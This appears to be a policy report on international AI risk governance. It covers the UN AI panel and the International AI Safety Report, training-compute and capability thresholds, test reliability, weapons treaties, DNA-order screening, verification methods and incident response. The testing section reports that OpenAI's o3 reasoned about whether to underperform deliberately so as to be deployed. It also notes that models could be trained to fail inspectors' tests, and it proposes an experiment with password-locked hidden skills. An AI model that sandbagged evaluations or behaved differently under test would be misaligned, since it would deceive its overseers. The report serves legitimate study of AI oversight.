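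The Assembly approved that list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, who it said had a role in managing a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer. The panel still has two American members and two Chinese ones.

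The International AI Safety Report gives governments less influence over who writes it. They nominate an advisory panel, but its members only give technical feedback. A separate team of more than 30 people decides the content, and Yoshua Bengio, the chair, has final responsibility. China, India and the European Union nominated advisers for the second edition, in 2026. The United States supported the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to back the final version.

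Chinese experts therefore take part in both groups, while the American government, which oversees most of the leading developers, supports neither. But Brookings reports that Washington still sent working-level officials to the Geneva dialogue in July.

### What the two groups found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out five months after the second International AI Safety Report. Both cover the main dangers on the short lists.

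| Danger | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions; it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold people back | AI is lowering the expertise needed; the real extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in one competition; attackers or defenders may gain more | Models find old flaws quickly; fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 |
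| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving; experts disagree widely about the likelihood | The risk grows as agents gain autonomy, and current oversight can't manage it adequately |

The two groups seem to differ most on loss of control, but much of the difference comes from dates and definitions. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and they used the term only for cases where people could regain control at extreme cost or not at all. Both documents predate the attack on Hugging Face, which would not have met the stricter definition because OpenAI was able to cut off its agents' access.

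Both groups admit there is much they don't know about biological weapons, which fits the mixed results of the laboratory trials. A government could quote either document to justify delay or action.

The UN panel wrote its report in about a month and a half. At the launch, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, called it "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. The panel therefore probably left out some warnings that a majority of its members would have supported. Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, which is encouraging because the members came from 37 countries, including Russia, China and the United States.

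Agreement between the two documents is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

Neither group will say where duties should begin. The Assembly told the UN panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and Bengio defended this at the launch. He said that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. A threshold needs both, because scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone start an epidemic, but governments have to decide how much of that risk they will accept. Similarly, in climate policy, scientists estimated the damage at different temperatures, and governments chose the limits in the Paris Agreement.

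The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI. The panel can study how a terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen, but not how an army might do the same. An agreement on biological weapons would have to cover both.

### Computing power

The simplest threshold counts the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

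where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and $D$ is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the threshold in some laws but not in others.

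| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Above |
| California, SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Below |
| New York, RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Below |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act and its decree | $10^{26}$ | Below |
| President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in 2025 | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Below |
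| Band suggested for an international agreement | $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ | Below |

Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a government can act early. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write dangerous test questions, and the figure is the same in every country. Existing laws also set fairly similar thresholds, so a treaty could adopt $10^{26}$ operations without requiring California, New York or South Korea to change theirs.

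But the figure measures computing effort rather than danger, and the effort needed for a given ability keeps falling. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a tenfold fall every two years, a dangerous ability that takes $10^{27}$ operations today would take $10^{26}$ in two years and $10^{25}$ in four. A threshold at the top of the suggested band, which spans a factor of ten, would then be as lax in two years as one at $10^{28}$ would be now.

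Negotiators could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, but then the rule would apply to more and more models, most of them harmless. They could also let a technical body revise it, as Scholefield and colleagues propose. Governments would have to trust that body, because a small change in the threshold could put one country's companies under the rule and leave out another's.

A different problem is that a model can become much more capable after its main training run, for little extra money. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. DeepSeek then gave the same base model extra training in reasoning and released the result in January 2025 as R1, which solved 80%. By DeepSeek's own figures, the extra training cost about $294,000, compared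 with $5.6 million for the base model.

California sensibly counts later training towards its total, but R1 would still fall far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements came increasingly from this later training. A count of training operations also leaves out the extra computing power that models use when they answer. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and a treaty would need a similar provision.

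### Capability and expected harm

AI companies already use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI set a threshold at models that give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that give people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could easily reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, even though the two sound alike.

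Governments might copy OpenAI's fixed baseline, because it would reveal the gradual rise in danger that comparisons between new models miss.

The third kind of threshold limits expected harm, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size. Suppose governments set a limit of 10 expected deaths a year for any one model. A company runs a model on its own computers with good safeguards, and experts think it adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is one death a year, within the limit. The company then publishes the model's parameters, and users remove the safeguards. If the added chance rises to one in 10,000, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, ten times the limit.

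R1 shows how the three can come apart. It falls below every general computing threshold in the table. A capability rule could still cover it while leaving out V3, if the line ran somewhere between their test scores. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so a harm rule would treat it more strictly than an equally able model that stayed on a company's computers. (The mathematics contest only illustrates the point, since being good at mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous.)

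Expected harm is what governments care about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody can observe a yearly chance of one in a million, and experts could disagree in good faith by a factor of 100. Definitions of a catastrophe also differ. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the Delphi study of 24 AI risks set the threshold at a million deaths. The lower threshold suits a state legislature, but rival powers might be more likely to sign a treaty based on something closer to the higher one.

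### What became of the Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said in a joint statement that they would identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included AI that could help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that could evade human oversight. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

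The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The New Delhi declaration and the call by 22 leaders this September contained none either.

Companies did more than governments. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. As a result, developers themselves wrote most of the thresholds that limit the most powerful models. The United Nations panel noted that there are no standard tests for these thresholds and that nobody outside the companies checks them. The main reason to want a public threshold is that a company under commercial pressure can rewrite its own.

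### Why two tests of the same model disagree

A common capability threshold would need tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Current tests often don't, even when everyone is honest.

Two countries can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous because they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report 5%. One that allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success will report $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the danger threshold is 50%, only the second institute will find that the model exceeds it. The wording of the instructions, the software tools and the time limit also affect the result. The UN panel cites a test of AI research skills on which agents beat human experts at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks.

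Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from it, while testing with them off shows what someone who stole it could get. Both results are useful, but a treaty that didn't specify which one counted would let each government report whichever it preferred.

A model that scores 50% on a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Two careful laboratories testing the same model could therefore get results on opposite sides of a threshold by chance alone.

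**Models that recognise a test**

Bengio and colleagues print some of the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model produced during an evaluation. It includes questions about whether the model was supposed to do badly on purpose so as to be deployed, and whether the task was really a test of its alignment. The UN panel adds that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. This may be the bigger worry for a treaty, because a government could have its developers train a model to fail a foreign inspector's tests.

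Testers keep the best questions about pathogens private because published ones could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data, which would let the model memorise the answers. But secrecy also prevents other governments from checking the results. China would have little reason to accept a finding against a Chinese model if it rested on questions that only Americans had seen.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on a difficult set of science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% this year. A test that every leading model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. A treaty that specified a particular test and passing score would probably be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it.

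### What the institutes have tested together

The best attempt to make results comparable comes from a network of government AI security institutes. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States and Britain were founding members, but China is not a member. A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

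Its members have published three joint tests.

1. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages. They found that apparently minor differences in method could change the results.
2. In early 2025, Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. How well the safeguards held up depended on the language and the type of harm. Automated graders and human reviewers also differed in how they judged the answers.
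3. Later in 2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The members said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and they did not try to rank the models.

These exercises were useful because a government that tested a model only in English could miss weaknesses that show up in Telugu or Swahili. But of the dangers on the short lists, the three tests covered only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. The second test used models that anyone could download, which avoided the question of who gets access to a company's unreleased model. The White House's request to keep new models from Britain's institute has made that question harder.

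Scientists from rival countries at least agree on what needs research. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. It sets out priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Better measurement is one of those priorities. The document is good evidence that American and Chinese scientists can work on thresholds together, but it also shows that in 2025 they didn't yet have the tools.

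### Whether an uncertain threshold can bind a state

There is a strong case against putting capability thresholds into a treaty. A state should be able to know whether it is complying, as it can with a computing threshold. With a capability threshold, it might approve a model in good faith and learn six months later that a better way of prompting takes the model over the threshold. Its rivals could then call the approval a violation. A less honest state could choose weak tests and never find a dangerous capability. The countries that tested hardest would report the most models over the threshold and accept the most restrictions, so the treaty would discourage thorough testing.

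Supporters of thresholds can reply that states have accepted uncertain measurements before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two. The two governments agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The United States still accused the Soviet Union of cheating for years, partly because it had misjudged how Soviet rock carried the waves. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

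The precedent suggests that countries can calibrate their measurements together, but it took 16 years, and AI models, unlike bombs, can behave differently when they are being tested. AI tests also have to keep changing as models improve. It would be unwise to let a single score determine whether a country has breached a treaty.

States could instead bind themselves to a procedure. Developers would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. They would run the tests with safeguards both on and off, using methods the institutes had agreed on. If the results could not rule out a dangerous ability, the developer would have to add safeguards, as several companies did voluntarily in 2025. A state would break the agreement if it skipped the tests or hid or ignored the results, but not if an honest result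 later proved wrong.

This answers most of the objection about good faith, but not the one about gentle tests, which depends on whether anyone can check how another country tests its models. "Could not rule out" is also a low threshold, and as models improve, nearly all of the leading ones may meet it. Governments would then need a second, higher threshold for banning a release, and there isn't yet enough scientific evidence to set one.

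The UN General Assembly resolution gives governments a place to start by requiring the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to hold intergovernmental talks on "common understandings on priority areas". The UN panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue next May, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. At the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may then decide whether the panel continues.

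### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute over capability thresholds is partly about how often competent testers reach the same verdict, which is an empirical question. Nobody has measured this for the most dangerous abilities, though a study would be fairly cheap.

Researchers could prepare 20 versions of an open-weight model. They would train some in an unusual but harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, and train a few of those to show the skill only when given a password. Institutes in several countries, including China, would test all 20 without knowing how each had been trained, and each institute would report which versions had passed an agreed threshold.

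Two institutes that each flagged half the models at random would agree about half the time. If real institutes agreed on 18 or 19 of the 20 and caught most of the hidden cases, the claim that capability thresholds are too uncertain to bind states would be much weaker. If they agreed on only 12 or 13, governments would do better to rely on computing power for now, despite its faults. The most worrying result would be if they agreed with each other but all missed the hidden skills, because a shared threshold would then falsely reassure every country. Governments could take part without revealing their secret questions about pathogens.

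## Whether weapons treaties cover misuse of AI, and whether compliance could be checked

Shared tests could identify dangerous models, but governments also need a legal duty to act on the results and a way to catch countries that don't. Part of that duty already exists for biological and chemical weapons. Under treaties that nearly every government accepted decades ago, anyone who makes such a weapon with AI's help is almost certainly breaking the law. But those treaties place no duties on the companies that build the models, and only the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspectors.

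### What existing law forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 member states, according to The Washington Times. Members have promised never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful work can't justify. The ban applies whatever the "method of production", so a government that made such a pathogen with a language model's help would still break it. Each member must also prevent these activities on its own territory.

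The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and has an amount suited to that use. The ban would therefore cover anyone who made a new nerve agent as a weapon, even if an AI system had proposed it. Members must criminalize violations by anyone on their territory and by their own citizens abroad.

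In 2004 the UN Security Council added a rule about terrorists, Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including the few that never joined the conventions. Governments may not support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must outlaw making or acquiring such weapons, and helping or paying someone else to do so. They must also control related materials, which can include technology on their own export control lists. A committee reviews what governments report, but it has no inspectors and can't punish anyone.

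A new ban on making biological weapons with AI, which Amodei suggested to the Security Council, would therefore forbid very little that is legal now. It would be useful mainly if it specified what developers must do to prevent such weapons.

### What the law leaves to developers

Neither the conventions nor the resolution requires a company to test a model, block dangerous requests, protect the model from thieves or report a suspicious user. The closest thing is the ban on assistance. Members of the chemical convention may not help "anyone", in any way, to do what it prohibits. (The matching clause in the biological convention covers only help to states and international organisations, although a separate one bans transferring weapons to any recipient.)

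Assisting someone normally requires knowing what they are doing. A company that sells a model to 100 million people is not an accomplice in the ordinary sense if one of them misuses it. No court or treaty body has said when a careless release would count as assistance.

The law is also unclear about designs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical convention, describes an experiment with a commercial drug-discovery model. Researchers changed the model's settings, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The researchers wanted to warn people and made none of the molecules. Someone who meant harm could produce the same list, and a prosecutor would have little evidence of intent until that person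 bought chemicals.

Governments could use resolution 1540 to treat a powerful model as controlled technology. The United States did something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted any model whose parameters were already public, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Export laws generally exempt published information, which makes sense for a scientific paper but is harder to defend for a model that can explain the paper to a beginner and answer questions about it.

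### Checking orders for DNA

Someone without a sample of a virus can order pieces of its genetic material from a company that makes DNA. Many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and ask about the customer. Neither convention mentions these checks, and most suppliers do them voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of one supplier, calls this "largely an honor system" in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

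The United States has gone further than most. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. Life scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified;
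- check who their customers are;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must not run any job that the screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

A privately funded laboratory can still buy from anyone. Two bills in Congress could close this gap, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The European Commission says that national screening rules differ or don't exist. Its proposed Biotech Act would address this, but ministers first debated it only in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech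 directive*.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American screening rules could spread through trade rather than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but trade would put no pressure on a small company that sells only in its own country, and an attacker would look for that sort of supplier. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks and similarly finds that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

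AI can also weaken the checks. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look different but do the same harm, or help someone split an order into pieces that each look harmless. Better software can catch some of this, but suppliers would have to compare orders to catch a customer who splits one among several companies.

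Even so, unlike any rule about models, DNA screening applies no matter which AI system the customer used, or in which country, because the order still has to go through a supplier.

### Why only one of the conventions has inspectors

Members of the chemical convention declare their relevant plants and chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of almost any site in another country, though none has yet done so. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. The biological convention has no comparable system of inspection. Its members are supposed to exchange yearly reports about laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody is responsible for checking the reports.

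This is partly because an army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, and the factories that make it need unusual ingredients, whereas a country could keep a small vial of bacteria and grow the rest when it wanted. So much biological equipment also has both civilian and military uses that earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries, as Lewis notes.

Inspections could also expose commercial secrets. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or a way of growing it, and an inspector could carry away enough on a swab to copy it. Chemical manufacturers helped shape the inspections they now undergo, while much of the American drug industry resisted inspection.

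Governments negotiated for more than six years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that visits would expose company and defence secrets without catching a determined cheat. They had a point, because a vaccine plant that had made anthrax could look clean to an inspector a month later. Visits can still be worthwhile if they make cheating slower, riskier and more expensive, but there have been none since 2001.

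Inspections haven't made the chemical convention foolproof either, because inspectors are much better at confirming what a country declares than at finding what it leaves out. OPCW inspectors certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. But in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain accuses Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents, including in an attack that led to a woman's death in England in 2018. Russia denies this.

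### What the two conventions' members are doing about AI

Fifteen experts studied AI for the OPCW throughout 2025, with American and European funding and one meeting held in Shanghai. In their report, they acknowledge that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggest that it could help write certification standards. One of their 16 recommendations is that the OPCW list companies whose AI tools plan chemical syntheses, especially companies that don't check who their users are. They also want a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries.

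The experts pay particular attention to cloud laboratories, where a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots do the work. A RAND study they cite identified 15 organisations offering such services. Authorities have traditionally watched for people who buy suspicious chemicals or equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer may never buy any.

The experts also recommend that the OPCW use AI to look for new ways of making known weapons from chemicals that aren't on the convention's lists. An attacker with similar software could search for the same routes. The ban would still apply, but declarations and routine visits depend heavily on those lists, so the declarations would show nothing unusual.

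The member states' working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention holds its last session in Geneva on 7–11 December. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of their final report. The report would create the convention's first body of scientific advisers and another working group to discuss compliance and verification.

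The missing 6.5% could still undo agreement on the rest, because the group works by consensus and any delegation can go back on earlier agreements if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. The Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

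Success would mean only that delegates had agreed to talk about verification, 25 years after the last attempt ended. But the scientific advisers could start work on AI much sooner, because the chair wants the convention's 2027 review conference to put the decisions into effect immediately.

### What became of the American offer

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which seemed to reverse more than 20 years of American policy. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the convention's talks that December.

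Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help:

- filling in and improving the yearly reports;
- flagging worrying research;
- watching supply chains;
- detecting an attack early and finding out who was responsible;
- screening DNA orders.

He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it to AI. The officials avoided answering a question about how anyone would know that such a system worked.

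The idea had been well received abroad. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*, a Kremlin spokesman praised it and said countries should write it into international agreements. But when the working group met again in August 2026, the only new working paper at the opening came from Iran, on another subject.

Using AI to check countries' yearly reports has some merit. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how AI could compare the reports with scientific papers, company records and other public sources in many languages to find omissions. If a country reported no work on a pathogen but its scientists had published ten papers about it, software could detect the discrepancy within minutes, and a diplomat could then ask for an explanation.

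Such a system would raise questions about a country's compliance but would not settle them. It would have the least data on countries that publish little, and people running a secret programme would avoid publishing anything. Other governments would also want to see the data and repeat the analysis before they trusted an accusation based on American software. A shared system run by the convention's own staff would be more convincing, but the convention has only a handful of staff.

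### Ways to check an agreement on AI

An agreement about AI models would need different methods, because inspectors would be looking for software rather than germs.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on data centres and chips | Who could train a very large model | What the chips are doing; smuggled chips | Sellers hold much of the data; no international register |
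| Inspections | Whether a training run matches the developer's records | Sites nobody has declared | Researchers have tested parts of it; rivals have never tried it |
| Joint model tests | What a particular model can do | Hidden skills; a different model kept elsewhere | Allies have run small exercises without China |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and what people intend | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Legal protection in some countries only |
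| Intelligence | Large buildings, purchases, private messages | Software; small projects | Mature, but each state keeps its evidence secret |

Large training runs are the easiest part to see. Suppose an agreement covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in several existing laws. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about

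$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a large town. Newer chips reduce these numbers, but the project still would not fit in a basement. Very few factories can make such chips, so governments could ask the manufacturers who bought them and ask the buyers where the chips are.

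Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are calculating. The largest new data centres use about a gigawatt, so a forbidden run could use less than 5% of one centre's power and look like ordinary business. An American chip register would also not include the chips China makes.

Smaller projects would go entirely undetected. DeepSeek's extra training for R1, for example, cost about $294,000, which would pay for 500 chips for 12 days at $2 an hour per chip.

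**Inspecting a training run**

Under one proposal for inspections inside data centres, a developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the training data and instructions. An inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat the calculation from the first copy and check whether the result matched the next copy. Repeating 1% of the work could expose a developer who had invented the records. But two honest runs can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, and a dishonest developer might gradually make changes small enough to fall within that margin. The inspector would also see the data and methods that companies guard most closely, unless the check ran on sealed machines that both sides trusted. Nobody has built such machines for use between rivals.

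Joint tests of a finished model have the weaknesses described in the last section, and a government could also give inspectors a harmless version and use another. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change, can show that two copies are identical, but inspectors would still need access to the computers that customers or soldiers use.

People who work on secret projects have given the most useful evidence in the past. Western governments had long suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only when one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. UN inspectors began work in Iraq in 1991, but the government admitted making biological agents only in July 1995, after the inspectors had traced imports of far more nutrient for growing bacteria than the country's hospitals could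 use. It admitted filling weapons with the agents after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. Exposing the Iraqi programme took four years and a combination of trade records, inspections and an insider, none of which had been enough alone.

AI companies employ thousands of people who could report a breach, and California's SB 53 protects some who report catastrophic risks. Chinese engineers would take a much greater risk by contacting a foreign inspector, and so would Americans on a classified project. An agreement could promise to protect anyone who reported a breach to an international body, though governments would be reluctant to protect people who revealed military secrets.

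Intelligence agencies fill some of the gaps. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites that checked their missile limits, which made spying a recognised part of arms control. But intelligence can be badly wrong. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, partly because of satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis treats this as a mistake about biological weapons, but American officials at the time spoke of an ingredient for nerve gas, and they never produced convincing proof of it.

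### Models that anyone can download

Most of these methods depend on finding a large data centre or a company that stands to lose from breaking the rules. Misusing an open-weight model requires neither, because people can run copies on a few rented machines without any company seeing what they ask. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that even honest users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it. Licences don't help much. For example, Meta's terms forbade military use, but researchers in China allegedly used its models for that purpose.

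Inspectors can't count or seal the copies of a published AI model, and a government can't guarantee that nobody on its territory will misuse one. The danger would therefore still spread even if no state cheated on a treaty.

Publishing a model is easy to observe. If an agreement required developers to test powerful models before publishing them, any government could check a public website for models published without a test report. Another country could not hide a breach, but it could not undo one either, so this check would deter only companies that care about their reputation or their government's reaction.

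Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another considers too dangerous. They would make openness depend on evidence about risk. That is sensible, but a stricter standard would also block more beneficial uses. Open models let researchers in poorer countries study and adapt AI without asking an American or Chinese company for permission, and most of these models will never cause harm. A rule that restricted only models that fail an agreed biological test would leave nearly all of these uses unaffected.

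### How quickly a breach does harm

Suppose all the checks together have a 20% chance each year of catching a secret breach. If each year is independent, the chance of catching it within $t$ years is $1 - 0.8^t$, or about 49% over three years. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the breach takes to do harm.

| Time before the breach can do harm | Chance of catching it first |
|---|---|
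| One day (publishing a model) | Less than 0.1% |
| Three months (one large training run) | 5% |
| One year | 20% |
| Three years (building a secret laboratory and weapon) | 49% |
| Ten years | 89% |

A state planning a three-year weapons programme would face a nearly even chance of being caught, and might decide against it. A developer planning a three-month training run could almost ignore the same inspectors. For them to have an even chance of catching that run, their chance of detecting a violation within a year would have to be 94%. Annual visits would be far too infrequent, so agreements on AI need continuous checks, such as meters on chips or inspectors who stay on site.

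The Soviet programme suggests that a 20% yearly chance of detection may be too high an estimate for biology. The programme grew rapidly from about 1973, and Western governments had no detailed inside account of it for 16 years. If the yearly chance had been 20%, it would have stayed hidden that long only about 3% of the time. One case can't establish the true figure, but it is a reason not to assume that existing methods do better against a closed state.

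Adding more methods of checking compliance helps less when they share a weakness. Four independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching a breach within a year, would together have a 59% chance of catching it. But if all four rely on knowing where the building is, a state could defeat them all by hiding it.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one of 100 sites is cheating, and each year's checks have a 20% chance of catching it and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each honest site. On average, that produces about two false alarms a year and one true alarm every five years, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. Governments would need a way to ask questions and visit a site before they accused anyone or attacked it, as the United States did in Sudan in 1998.

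### What could be checked today

| Promise | Could other countries check it now? | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make biological weapons | No, except through intelligence and defectors | Fuller yearly reports, a right to ask questions, and visits |
| Not to make chemical weapons | Partly; inspectors visit declared sites | Updated lists, and oversight of cloud laboratories |
| To screen DNA orders | Partly | Laws that cover every supplier, and test orders |
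| To test very large models | Only where a company admits outsiders | A register of chips, and inspectors from rival countries |
| To isolate risky models during tests | Only from inside the company | Permanent inspectors with access to the records |
| To spare hospitals from cyberattacks | Only after an attack, and with difficulty | Faster joint investigation |

The two promises about models cover much of what countries could usefully agree on about loss of control. Checking them depends mostly on access. The leading American developers have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of their own staff, so friendly parties are about to work through the practical problems of sharing records and protecting secrets. Letting in a rival government's inspectors would be a much bigger step. A promise not to manipulate people isn't in the table because governments haven't agreed what would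 count as breaking it.

DNA screening looks like the best place to begin. A government can test whether foreign suppliers screen their orders by ordering harmless fragments that a good system ought to flag. This needs no treaty body and little cooperation from the other side. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The American policy already provides for such tests of its own suppliers. If other countries tested one another's suppliers and shared the results, they could see within months who was keeping the promise to screen. Screening would work just as well on a customer who had designed the order with a downloaded model.

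## How governments would warn each other and respond to an incident

Screening and testing will miss some dangers, and governments may then have only hours to limit the damage. A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes severe harm, and the term includes theft of a model and loss of control. No international body is responsible for receiving urgent reports of such incidents. Apart from the narrow deal between the United States and China, a government that learns of one generally has no duty to warn others.

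### Who would do what

| Step | Who would act today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer or the victim's security staff | Monitoring that catches trouble while it is happening |
| Classify | Each company or agency, by its own rules | A shared scale of severity |
| Notify | The developer, which mostly chooses whom to tell | A duty to warn the victim's government, and a contact point with staff on duty at all hours |
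| Contain | The developer cuts off the model, and victims repair their systems | A plan for a stolen or published model |
| Investigate | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | A right of access for the countries affected |
| Learn | Anyone who reads what companies choose to publish | Routine sharing of near misses |

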